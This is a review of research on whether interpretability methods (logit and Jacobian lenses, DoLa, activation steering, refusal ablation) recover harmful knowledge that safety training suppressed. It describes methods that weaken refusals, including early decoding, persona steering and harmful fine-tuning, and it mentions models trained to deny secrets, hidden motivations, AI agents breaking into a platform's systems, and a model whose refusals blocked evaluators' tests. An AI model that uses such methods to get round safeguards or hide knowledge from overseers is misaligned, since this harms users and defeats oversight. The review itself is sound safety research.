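# Whether techniques for eliciting hidden knowledge also recover harmful content that safety training suppressed

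## What safety training changes, and the techniques that read or alter a model's internals

In AI safety research, eliciting hidden knowledge means finding out what a language model has learned but does not state in its normal output. Researchers do this by questioning the model in unusual ways and by reading or altering the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They mainly want to catch models that withhold information or hide a skill. But AI developers also deliberately train models to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with a cyberattack. This training mainly changes what a model expresses and leaves much of the harmful knowledge in place, so techniques for eliciting hidden knowledge might recover that harmful knowledge too.

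### How a model arrives at the next word

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. Given the words "The official language of France is", it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "French" gets one of the highest. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The computation passes through a stack of layers. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and each layer updates that vector. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying models' internals, a layer has two parts. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward block then works on each position separately, and researchers often describe it as a memory, because patterns in its input call up stored associations. Both blocks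 add their output to the vector that came in:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + aₗ + fₗ

Here xₗ is the vector entering layer l, aₗ is what the attention block adds, and fₗ is what the feed-forward block adds. These intermediate values are the model's activations. The model computes new activations for each text, but its weights, the parameters that store what it learned in training, stay the same between requests.

In the output step, which follows the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one column per token. This gives every token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Because all the layers add to the same running total, a vector from an intermediate layer has as many entries as the final one, so researchers can apply the output step to it too. The result is approximate, because an intermediate layer may encode information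 in a form that doesn't match the output step.

### What safety training does

A model picks up most of its knowledge in its main training run, when it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Safety training comes afterwards and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and the model learns from the ratings. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, distinguishes safety training from an earlier defence, filtering harmful material out of the training text so that the model never learns it. Filtering is difficult with datasets of this size, and some knowledge is hard to give up because it is useful as well as dangerous. For example, the coding skill that makes a model commercially valuable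 also helps with attacks on computer systems. So developers also train models to resist misuse even when the models have dangerous knowledge.

The rating procedure doesn't require that knowledge to disappear, because a refusal earns the same rating whether or not the facts are still in the weights. The model also needs many of the same facts for acceptable answers. Knowledge is suppressed if it remains in the model but doesn't appear in its normal output. It counts as removed only when the methods researchers have tried can no longer recover it, so any finding of removal is provisional. Even for "unlearning", which is training meant to delete particular knowledge, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than delete it.

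A small amount of retraining can remove a model's refusals. In an experiment on defending models against harmful retraining, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, retrained a code-writing model on a few hundred examples of compliance with harmful requests, then tested it on three sets of requests for malicious code. The most damaging examples were general ones unrelated to coding. After the model was trained on them, attacks succeeded 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the test set. These examples can hardly have taught the model to write malicious code, so the more likely explanation is that it already had the skill and the retraining removed the refusal. However, the tests measure harmful compliance, so the code the model wrote may not work.

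### Recognition, knowledge, ability and willingness

It helps to separate four things that a single refusal can conceal:

- *Recognition*: the model's activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.
- *Knowledge*: the relevant facts are in the weights.
- *Ability*: the model can assemble those facts into an answer that is correct and complete enough to use.
- *Willingness*: the model gives the answer when someone asks. The word is shorthand for how likely the model is to comply and implies nothing about intentions.

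There is good evidence that a model's recognition of harm is separate from its willingness to comply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at two points in the prompt. At the end of the user's instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to comply. A few tokens later, at the end of the whole prompt, they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. The paper then appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and pushed the activations for a harmless request in one of two directions. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer to yes, while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at no, although the same push tends to produce refusals when the model is simply responding to the request.

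Tian and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different method. They trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to tell harmful from benign requests using only a model's activations, before and after harmful retraining. In the later layers of all three models they studied, the probes scored above 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, even though the retrained models complied with about 97% to 98% of harmful requests in one test set. This shows that information about harmfulness is still present in the retrained models, but not that they use it. Tian and colleagues also point out that they trained a fresh probe for each version of each model, so the original safety mechanism may well have changed. A probe can also succeed by detecting the vocabulary of harmful requests. *HARC* (2026) treats the separation between harmfulness and refusal as a weakness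 to repair, and proposes training that ties the two directions together.

Models also decline to answer when they lack the information, which makes it harder to tell from the outside whether a model is unwilling to answer or doesn't know. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes an attempt to teach models both kinds of refusal under one protocol. Models that received the safety training first refused harmful requests but did noticeably worse on general tasks and ordinary factual questions, while those trained in the reverse order kept their general performance. Refusal training can evidently affect answers to questions unrelated to safety, so a wrong or missing answer is weak evidence that a model never learned the fact.

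A model's refusals can prevent evaluators from measuring its ability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests of two recent models by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test or measure the model's ability on those tasks.

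Even a model's willingness to comply can vary within a single response. Tian and colleagues gave a model one round of harmful retraining, then measured how likely it was to open with a refusal on each of 110 harmful requests. That probability was above 90% for 32 requests, yet 22 of those still ended in harmful content. Judging by the first word alone would have classed nearly all of those as refusals.

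Studies often score refusal and harm separately for this reason. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), the source of one of the techniques below, counts an output as a refusal if it contains any of a list of stock phrases, and uses a second model to classify the output as safe or unsafe. Neither score establishes that the content is true or that anyone could act on it, so an output that complies and sounds alarming may still be wrong.

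### Why researchers want to elicit hidden knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) named the problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that operates a vault protecting a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and the system chooses plans whose forecasts look good to people. Some of those plans might tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a fake. To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, even though the footage shows no sign of it.

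People can train an additional part, a "reporter", to answer questions about what is really happening, but only on cases where they know the right answer. Two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One translates the predictor's information into human terms. The other works out what a person would believe after watching the video, so it is wrong exactly when the video fools people. Training on checkable cases doesn't guarantee getting the first, so ARC did not regard simply asking the model as a solution.

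A model that refuses harmful requests presents a somewhat different problem from the one that worried ARC, which involved facts that people could not verify at all. Developers taught the model to withhold harmful answers, and experts can often check those answers once they have them. In both cases, though, information shapes the model's computation without reaching its output. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* by training models to act on a particular fact while denying any knowledge of it. They looked inside the models because they reasoned that a model must represent a secret somewhere in order to act on it.

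Auditors have relied heavily on what models write, including the reasoning that many models write out before an answer, but that evidence may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Tools that read activations offer a partial substitute. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces one that translates activations into ordinary sentences. In a test on a model trained to have a hidden motivation, auditors who could not see the training data identified the motivation 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it. The tool sometimes invents details that were never in the text, so Anthropic tries to corroborate its findings by other methods.

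### Four techniques

Four techniques come up repeatedly in research on refusing models. They differ in how much they disturb the model.

The logit lens reads a model's activations without changing what the model does. It applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer and lists the words that score highest.

Layer contrast changes decoding, the step where software chooses a word from the model's probabilities. It makes a word more likely to be chosen if the word's probability rises between an early layer and the last one, on the assumption that later layers contribute more of the factual knowledge.

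Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations while the model is running, to push the output towards some trait. Steering can make a model refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones.

Refusal-direction ablation is also an intervention. It uses a direction in activation space along which requests the model refuses differ from those it answers. Researchers remove the activations' component along this direction and check whether the model still refuses.

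Readouts and interventions support different conclusions. Zhang and colleagues class the logit lens, a readout, as correlational because a word may score highly at some layer without contributing to the answer. They regard methods that alter a component and measure the effect as much stronger evidence about causes, although the alteration can introduce artefacts. If a model starts giving harmful answers after an intervention, those answers may therefore reflect stored knowledge, or they may be fabrications caused by the alteration.

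### Who can look inside

All four techniques require more access than a chat window provides. The logit lens requires activations and the matrix used in the output step, layer contrast requires word probabilities from intermediate layers, and the two interventions require a way to change activations or weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into levels. Black-box access is limited to sending queries and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about internals, such as word probabilities or some activations, and white-box access covers the whole system, including the ability to retrain it.

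Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which gives them white-box access. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites an estimate from the UK government's AI institute that the most capable open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Anyone with suitable hardware and expertise can therefore apply these techniques to a fairly recent model, and no company can monitor or stop them.

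Outside auditors of closed models usually have much less access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes their access to internals as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports a recent case in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. Companies resist wider access because it could expose trade secrets and private data, and Charnock and colleagues add that leaked findings about safeguards could help attackers. They suggest controlled interfaces that would let evaluators run some internal analyses without receiving the weights.

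More access to a model's internals does not always produce a better audit. When Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers to detect lies by four large models, the crucial improvement came from access to the hidden layer nearest the output. Access to deeper layers did not reliably help with kinds of lie absent from the classifiers' training data. Developers can also test a version of the model that does not refuse, which is simpler than any of these techniques. Charnock and colleagues note that even evaluators with black-box access can query such a version if the company provides one.

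### What would count as recovering harmful content

A technique that turns up something dangerous-looking in a refusing model may have recovered the content itself, an accurate answer specific enough to use. It may have found only signs of that content, such as the name of a chemical among the top-ranked words at an intermediate layer, which could simply reflect the topic of the question. Or it may have changed the model's willingness to answer, so that the model now answers as well or as badly as it would have without safety training. For misuse, a change in willingness can matter as much as a readout of hidden facts, if the answers are good. But it is a different finding about elicitation, because the technique need not have revealed any particular fact.

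Telling these apart requires an answer key, or at least a comparison with a version of the model that does not refuse. Few experimenters want to publish an answer key for weapons questions, so much of the evidence is indirect. Some studies read the intermediate layers of models as they refuse, and others change the decoding or intervene on refusal and score the output. Better-controlled experiments use harmless secrets that the researchers planted in the model. Political censorship in Chinese open-weight models provides a natural test, because anyone can check the suppressed facts against public sources. Attempts to recover knowledge after unlearning address the remaining possibility, that the model no longer contains the content.

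## Reading the intermediate layers of models that refuse

When a model refuses a request, its output step gives a high probability to an opening such as "Sorry" or "I can't". The logit lens shows whether other words are more probable at an earlier layer. Researchers have also used it to search for planted secrets and deleted facts, where they know which word to look for. They rarely know the word in advance for real harmful requests, so the results depend heavily on what they count as harmful content.

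### Turning activations into words

If u_w is the output matrix's column for token w, the logit lens scores that token at layer l as

score(w) = u_w · norm(xₗ)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and norm is a rescaling the model applies before its output step. Softmax then gives the probabilities.

This example uses a made-up model with two-entry vectors and a three-word vocabulary, and it leaves out the rescaling. For one request, the vector is (1.5, 0.5) at an intermediate layer and (0.5, 2) at the last layer.

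| Token | Column | Score, intermediate layer | Probability | Score, last layer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| danger | (2, 0) | 3 | 79% | 1 | 5% |
| sorry | (0, 2) | 1 | 11% | 4 | 95% |
| sure | (1, −1) | 1 | 11% | −1.5 | under 1% |

The model will probably open with "sorry", but "danger" ranks first in the readout from the intermediate layer. This means that the intermediate vector points in roughly the same direction as the unembedding matrix's column for "danger". The readout contains no information about the danger beyond that word.

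A layer that encodes information in a different form can mislead the logit lens. Suppose an earlier layer held the same information with its entries in the opposite order, (0.5, 1.5). The logit lens would give "sorry" a score of 3 and "danger" a score of 1, which is the wrong way round. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for such differences. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per small change in one number of the intermediate vector. The researchers averaged these tables over a thousand texts:

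Jₗ = average of ∂x_final,t′ / ∂xₗ,t over texts and over positions t and t′ ≥ t

score(w) = u_w · norm(Jₗ xₗ)

Here t is the position of the activation, and t′ is the same position or a later one. In the made-up model, the matrix Jₗ would swap the two entries back, so "danger" would score 3 again. If Jₗ leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

The logit lens ranks candidates for the next word. The Jacobian lens ranks words by how strongly an activation would, on average, promote them now or later in the text. Including later positions matters for refusals because it can reveal a concept even when the next word is bound to be "Sorry".

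In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens and the logit lens agreed closely in the last few layers, but the Jacobian lens also gave interpretable words in earlier layers where the logit lens did not. Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether these words affect the model's answers. They asked Claude to think of a sport, and "Soccer" appeared in the readout just before the model named it. When they swapped the soccer component of the activations for a rugby component, the model answered "Rugby".

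The Jacobian lens only finds concepts that correspond to single tokens, its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and the part of the activations it describes never accounts for more than 10% of their variation. It can also miss information that the model is using. For example, Claude correctly continued a passage written in the past tense, but "past" appeared in the readout only when the researchers asked when the events took place. Failing to find a harmful word is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

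### Apologies in the middle layers

*How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024), an early application of the logit lens to refusals, found no withheld answers. It used the lens at the last position of the prompt, where a model computes the first word of its response. In the first few layers of a Llama 2 chat model, the lens produced meaningless tokens. In the middle layers, it produced negative or apologetic words for harmful requests and positive words for harmless ones. Later layers turned these into the standard opening of a refusal or an answer.

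In the version of the model without safety training, the middle layers favoured the same neutral tokens, such as "answer", for both kinds of request. This suggests that safety training added the apologetic words. Across seven chat models, those with more consistent middle-layer words tended to comply less often with harmful requests. The correlation was −0.52 for plain requests and −0.81 for requests disguised to get past refusals, although seven models is a small sample.

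Zhou and colleagues read only the position that predicts the first word of the reply, so a method or list of ingredients was unlikely to appear there even if the model had stored one.

### Producing an answer from an earlier layer

Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, tried to obtain longer text with early decoding. They studied Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained model from Meta. The models they tested refused every request in a public test set of blatantly harmful requests, so they had another language model rewrite the requests to sound more innocent and kept 100 for evaluation. The rewriting removed the harmful meaning in roughly one case in ten. The response rate was 39% with no intervention.

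The researchers then replaced the last layer's vector with the vector from an intermediate layer, but only for the first word of the response. The model wrote the rest using all its layers. At the best single layer, the response rate was 40%, one percentage point above the baseline. The rate was 55% when the researchers counted a request as a success if early decoding at any of about a dozen layers produced a response.

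Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that harmful content remains in earlier layers and that safeguards act in later ones. Their figures for early decoding alone don't support their claim that harmful information is recoverable "most of the time" when the model refuses. If the pooled successes include requests the model already answered, early decoding overturned 16 of 61 refusals, or about a quarter.

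Even those 16 may not contain anything recovered from an earlier layer. Early decoding supplied one word, and the full model produced any harmful text after it, using all its layers, including those that supposedly hold the safeguards. Zhou and colleagues argue that the first token largely determines whether a response is safe. If so, early decoding may work simply by preventing the model from starting with an apology.

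Pooling creates a further problem because it compares a dozen attempts at each request with one ordinary response. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of turning a refusal into a response, thirteen attempts would succeed on about 23% of the refusals and raise the overall rate from 39% to about 53%, close to the reported figure. This is only an illustration, since neighbouring layers are unlikely to behave independently. A fairer test would give the unmodified model the same number of randomly sampled attempts. The researchers take the gap between 40% and 55% as a sign that different layers guard against different requests, but chance variation between layers would produce a similar gap.

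The scoring was also generous. A language model counted an output as a success if it began to answer the request or indicated willingness to do so, so "Sure, here is a plan" would count. The scoring did not measure whether the answers were correct. Human raters agreed only moderately about which outputs were harmful, scoring 0.415 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adding the language model's judgments lowered this to 0.378.

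An appendix to the paper describes a separate experiment that tests the claim better in some ways. The researchers used the original, blatant requests and kept only responses that contained a stock refusal phrase, which left 169 for Llama 2 and 157 for Vicuna, another chat model. They applied early decoding to the first few layers and asked three people to rate each output as safe, harmful or uninformative. Both models produced more harmful and more uninformative outputs than before, and the increase in harmful outputs was especially large for Vicuna.

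Agreement between the raters was lower here, at 0.324, and they were told to mark a response as harmful if it seemed likely to continue with harmful information. One output in the rating interface resembles a fragment of game data that advertises lessons on illegal drugs but contains no facts about them. The choice of layers is also hard to reconcile with the idea that harmful content was recovered. Zhou and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues both got mostly noise from the earliest layers, although they studied other models. A nearly arbitrary first word could disrupt a refusal without carrying any harmful information.

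### Changing the model's picture of the user

The same paper found larger effects from activation steering. For each of several traits, the researchers wrote about 100 statements that a person with the trait might make, turned them into yes-or-no questions, and averaged the difference between the activations for the two answers. They then added the resulting vector to the model's activations, or subtracted it, during a harmful request.

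Subtracting the vector for a selfish user raised the response rate from 39% to 53%, and adding it lowered the rate to 23%. Subtracting the vector for a close-minded or an unlawful user raised the rate to 48% in each case, while steering directly against refusal raised it only to 42%. Describing the user in words mostly made the model more cautious. Only statements from a "curious" user clearly raised the rate, to 46%, and statements from an "unlawful" user lowered it to 13%.

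To find out why steering worked, the researchers inserted the steered activations into a new prompt that asked the model to explain the user's motives. Subtracting the selfish vector made the motives it described more innocent. For example, when the request was to spread misinformation about a current event, the model said the user wanted to present a fictional study and encourage critical thinking. The vector seems to have affected the model's willingness to answer by changing how it interpreted the request.

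The answers often required no hidden knowledge. One request was for a news article containing inaccuracies that might cause panic, and a steered model invented a study linking mobile phones to cancer. Another was for a blog post about the benefits of a restrictive diet and exercise routine.

The experiment included a control vector for a person who prefers coffee to tea. Adding it raised the response rate to 45%, more than steering directly against refusal did, so differences of a few points should carry little weight. With early decoding as well, the response rate pooled over layers was 70% when the coffee vector was added and 77% when it was subtracted, compared with 79% for the most effective persona and 55% for early decoding alone. An unrelated vector did nearly as well as the best persona, which makes it more likely that the pooled rates partly measure how often a disturbed model fails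 to refuse when given enough attempts. A preliminary test on Google's Gemma 7B has the same problem, with pooled rates of 78% when the coffee vector was added and 58% when it was subtracted.

### DangerLens

*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) again reads out words, but with the Jacobian lens and a more careful comparison. It examines whether two models that refuse equally often can differ in the harmful concepts a readout finds inside them.

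The researchers used Qwen1.5 models from 2024, with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and made two versions of each. They gave one version safety training on 1,000 harmful prompts paired with safe responses. They first trained the other on harmful responses to the same prompts, then gave it identical safety training. They repeated this process three times at each size. After safety training, both versions complied with an average of under 0.5% of the requests in a standard test.

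However, when the researchers retrained both versions on 200 harmful examples, the previously exposed models complied more often: 25% versus 19% at the smallest size, 45% versus 33% at the middle size, and 47% versus 43% at the largest. At the middle size, the gap had disappeared by 800 examples.

For the internal comparison, the researchers gave each model 800 prompts, 100 in each of eight categories of harm. They applied the lens at the first word of the response and a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. At each of these points, they kept the 20 highest-ranked tokens from each layer in a band covering most of the second half of the model.

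Another language model judged each token using only the prompt, the category of harm and the token itself, with no indication of which version the token came from. It first rated whether the token expressed a concrete concept relevant to the request. In a second pass, it assigned the token a role, such as recognising a hazard, preventing harm, naming a harmful goal or supplying a means of causing harm. The researchers counted the concrete tokens that named a harmful goal or means, then averaged the counts across positions and layers.

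The table gives the count for the previously exposed version minus the count for the directly trained one, with 95% intervals. These figures come from one training run at each size.

| Model size | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | +0.111 (0.073 to 0.151) | −0.006 (−0.017 to 0.005) |
| 4 billion | +0.121 (0.049 to 0.198) | +0.052 (0.018 to 0.086) |
| 7 billion | +0.100 (0.032 to 0.169) | +0.035 (0.014 to 0.055) |

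The Jacobian lens separated the two versions better at every size, and at the smallest size the logit lens showed no clear difference. But a difference of 0.1 is small, about one extra harmful word in every ten lists of 20. The intervals cover variation between prompts within a single run, but not variation between training runs. Averaging the paper's category results over all three runs gives smaller differences, of about 0.07, 0.11 and 0.07. In some categories the difference was reversed, including cyberattacks and hate speech in the largest model.

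Each version had its own Jacobian lens, so part of the difference could have come from the lenses. Yang and colleagues checked this by reading both versions with one lens fitted to the original model. The differences stayed positive and grew, to 0.136, 0.302 and 0.242. This strengthens the case that the versions differ internally, but it also shows that the size of the measured difference depends heavily on the lens.

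In the human audit, one person rated 700 pairs of prompts and tokens, and a second rated 100 of the same pairs. They agreed on 94% of the shared pairs under a rule that allowed some tolerance. The main annotator confirmed 107 of the 110 explicit hazard terms that the language model had given its top rating. However, the audit checked relevance but not the assigned roles, so the study's central distinction, between recognising a hazard and supplying a means of harm, rests on the language model's judgements alone. Readers can't easily check these either, because Yang and colleagues keep the full lists of tokens under controlled access.

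The published examples of the counted words include "credentials", "phishing", "discreet", "secret" and "vulnerabilities". None appears in its prompt or in the refusal, and all of them appeared in harmful answers to the same prompts after retraining. But the researchers picked these cases after seeing the later answers, and "credentials" appeared in only one of the 72 lists for its prompt. The words are also ordinary ones that someone could guess from the topic, and a reader could not learn how to do anything from any of them.

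The design also does not directly test whether safety training hides what a model learned in its main training run. One version had recently been trained on 1,000 harmful answers, and the extra words may be traces of those answers or an effect of the additional training itself. A third version, given the same amount of harmless training first, would have helped to separate these explanations.

### Signs of danger and harmful content

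A word like "phishing" in a readout might be part of an answer that the model is withholding, or it might be part of the model's classification of the request, which a refusal depends on. According to the DangerLens guidelines, one term can name an attack, a means, a defence or a topic of legitimate analysis. The judge has to choose between these using only the prompt and the word, without evidence of how the model uses the word. Safety training may even add some of these words to the readout. Gurnee and colleagues found that after Claude's later training, safety concerns appeared in the readout while the model was still processing the user's message.

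Recognition of harm survives both harmful retraining and harmless retraining that happens to weaken refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight chat models to separate harmful from harmless requests. They retrained the models on harmless data, such as general instructions and maths problems, and applied the probes unchanged to the 138 resulting versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least ten percentage points.

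At the end of the user's request, the old probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the typical gap between the two groups had shrunk to 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusals, and to 87% in the others. The requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side. These results extend the earlier finding that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

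These probes output a single score for each request, and a question about making a weapon could score high even if the model had stored no useful facts about weapons. Part of the near-perfect accuracy also came from using different sources for the harmful and harmless requests. On new sources, the original models' probes scored between 0.83 and 0.96 (0.5 is guessing) at telling harmful requests from ordinary ones, and between 0.67 and 0.93 at telling them from harmless requests written to look harmful.

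After retraining on 1,600 ordinary examples, one Llama model answered a question about robbing a bank, but its plan began with an obvious step, researching the bank's security.

### Does suppression happen in the late layers?

Ghandeharioun and colleagues say the safeguards are in later layers, as other descriptions of safety training often do. If a model finished a harmful answer first and suppressed it afterwards, stopping at the right layer should reveal the answer. In their experiment, though, the best single layer, which was past the middle of the model, raised the response rate by one percentage point. Their steering vectors worked best at an earlier layer.

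Other studies find signs of refusal well before the last layer. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the apologetic words emerged from about halfway through a 32-layer model. Cao and colleagues compared versions of eight models with weakened and intact refusals. The two groups began to diverge between 30% and 69% of the way through, depending on the model. In five of the eight models the difference was visible by halfway, though it was largest in the last third.

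Lens readouts can make refusal appear to start in later layers than it does. Gurnee and colleagues found that Jacobian-lens readouts in Claude become meaningful about 38% of the way through the layers and turn into predictions of the next word after about 92%. When a model refuses, that next word will usually be the start of a refusal, whichever layers computed it. The same limitation applies to DangerLens, which found almost no difference between its two versions at the first layer and larger differences from the middle onwards, so the weak early result may be due to the lens as much as the model.

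Experiments that skip layers provide more direct evidence that later computation matters. *SAFEDEPTH* (Li and Harris, 2026) studied systems that save computing power by skipping some layers for some tokens. On one set of disguised harmful requests, Llama 3 8B gave harmful responses 8% of the time, compared with 42% for a version that skips layers only in the second half of the model.

When Li and Harris restored the skipped layers only while the model processed the prompt, the rate fell to 10%. When they restored them only while the model wrote its answer, the rate was 36%. The effect of a layer therefore depended on where in the text it operated as well as on its depth. Part of the drop to 10% came from indiscriminate caution, since refusals of harmless requests also rose from 12% to 28%. With the layers restored throughout, both rates were below 8%.

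Restoring skipped layers one at a time reduced harmful responses for some layers and increased them for others. Changing a single later layer could also determine whether a response was safe, even when earlier layers had already identified the request as harmful. Later layers contribute to refusals in this model, but they don't just filter an answer that is already complete.

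## Comparing early and late layers during decoding

Layer contrast favours words whose probability rises between an early layer and the last one. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to reduce factual errors and tested it on Meta's original LLaMA models, which had no safety training.

As evidence that specific facts emerge in later layers, Chuang and colleagues asked a 32-layer model who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, and in which year. The model's predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few layers, while its predictions for words such as "was" and "the", and for phrases copied from the question, barely changed after the middle of the model.

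### The formula

DoLa scores each word w by comparing its probability at the last layer with its probability at an early one:

score(w) = log( p_last(w) / p_early(w) )

Softmax undoes the logarithm, so a word's new probability is proportional to the ratio inside the brackets.

DoLa chooses the early layer separately for each token. It measures how much each candidate layer's predictions differ from the last layer's, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, and picks the layer with the largest divergence. The candidates all come from one part of the model, which the researchers select using a separate set of questions.

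DoLa also applies a plausibility cut-off, considering a word only if its probability at the last layer is at least a tenth of the top word's. The following made-up numbers, for a question about the capital of Washington state, show why this matters.

| Word | Early layer | Last layer | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| Olympia | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 | 1.10 |
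| banana | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 100 | 4.61 |

Ordinary decoding would most likely produce "Seattle", which is wrong. Under layer contrast, "Olympia" scores higher than "Seattle" because its probability has tripled. "Banana" would score higher than both, but DoLa excludes it because its final probability is below the cut-off of 0.05. "Olympia" ends up with a new probability of 73%.

### Gains on truthfulness tests

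Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Across four sizes of LLaMA, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points. For the largest model, that share rose from 35% to 49%.

The multiple-choice results depended partly on an implementation detail, whether the researchers applied the final softmax. On one measure, the smallest model's score rose from 40.6 to 63.8 without the softmax but only to 52.2 with it, so leaving it out accounted for about half the gain.

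DoLa also made the models less likely to decline to answer. The prompt in this test offered "I have no comment" as a possible reply, which the scoring treats as true but uninformative. The 33-billion-parameter model gave that reply 38% of the time under ordinary decoding and 8% of the time with DoLa. Many of the new answers were wrong. When asked about the effects of red shoes, the model declined to comment under ordinary decoding, but with DoLa it replied that they make it harder to hide. The share of true responses fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, but among informative responses it rose from about 46% to 53%.

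These models had no safety training, and the stock reply came from the prompt, so this result does not show that layer contrast undoes safety training. If a model's middle layers already give a high probability to a phrase copied from the prompt, later layers add little to it and the phrase gets a low score. DoLa also penalized repeated words. Common implementations of such penalties cover words in the prompt, which would make the stock reply less likely even without layer contrast.

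### Which way the contrast pushes a refusal

Based on the formula, layer contrast should strengthen a refusal that arises in late layers. The next example is inferred from the formula, again with made-up numbers.

| Word | Early layer | Last layer | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.20 | 0.90 | 4.5 | 1.50 |
| Sure | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.33 | −1.10 |

Like "Olympia", "Sorry" gains probability between the two layers, and DoLa raises it further, from 90% to 93%. The formula counts any late increase as a sign of knowledge, so it cannot distinguish a newly retrieved fact from a refusal learned in safety training.

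The result reverses if the refusal forms early. Suppose "Sorry" has a probability of 0.60 at both layers, while "Sure" rises from 0.10 to 0.40. "Sorry" then scores 0 and "Sure" scores 1.39, so the model would probably begin to comply.

However, the cut-off prevents any such reversal when the model is confident. If "Sorry" has a final probability above about 91%, all the other words together have less than 9%, which is under a tenth as much, so none of them can pass the cut-off, whichever early layer DoLa chooses.

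There is some evidence that refusal words arise late. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) applied the logit lens to 17 refusals by a 28-layer Qwen2.5 chat model. "Sorry" never ranked first before layer 22, and it ranked first in all 17 cases by layer 23. The paper cautions that this does not show where in the model the refusal is determined, but that matters less here because layer contrast depends only on word probabilities. The timing varies between models, and *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* found apologetic words from about halfway through a Llama model. But DoLa picks the candidate layer whose word probabilities differ most from the last layer's, so for a firm refusal it will tend to pick a layer where "Sorry" is still unlikely.

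### Refusal rates with DoLa

*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four chat models on harmful requests, using ordinary decoding and two versions of DoLa. One version draws its early layer from the lower half of the model, and the other draws it from the upper half. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model refused.

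| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa, lower half | DoLa, upper half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67.5 | 70.5 | 70.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.5 | 90.5 | 91.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0 | 87.0 | 92.5 |

Five of the eight DoLa results are higher than with ordinary decoding, two are the same and one is lower. Most of the differences are tiny. The rates move in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 requests, so the single decrease is two requests and the largest increase is nine. The formula would predict this pattern if the model already gave most refusals too high a probability for DoLa to change them, and DoLa made refusing slightly more likely in the rest.

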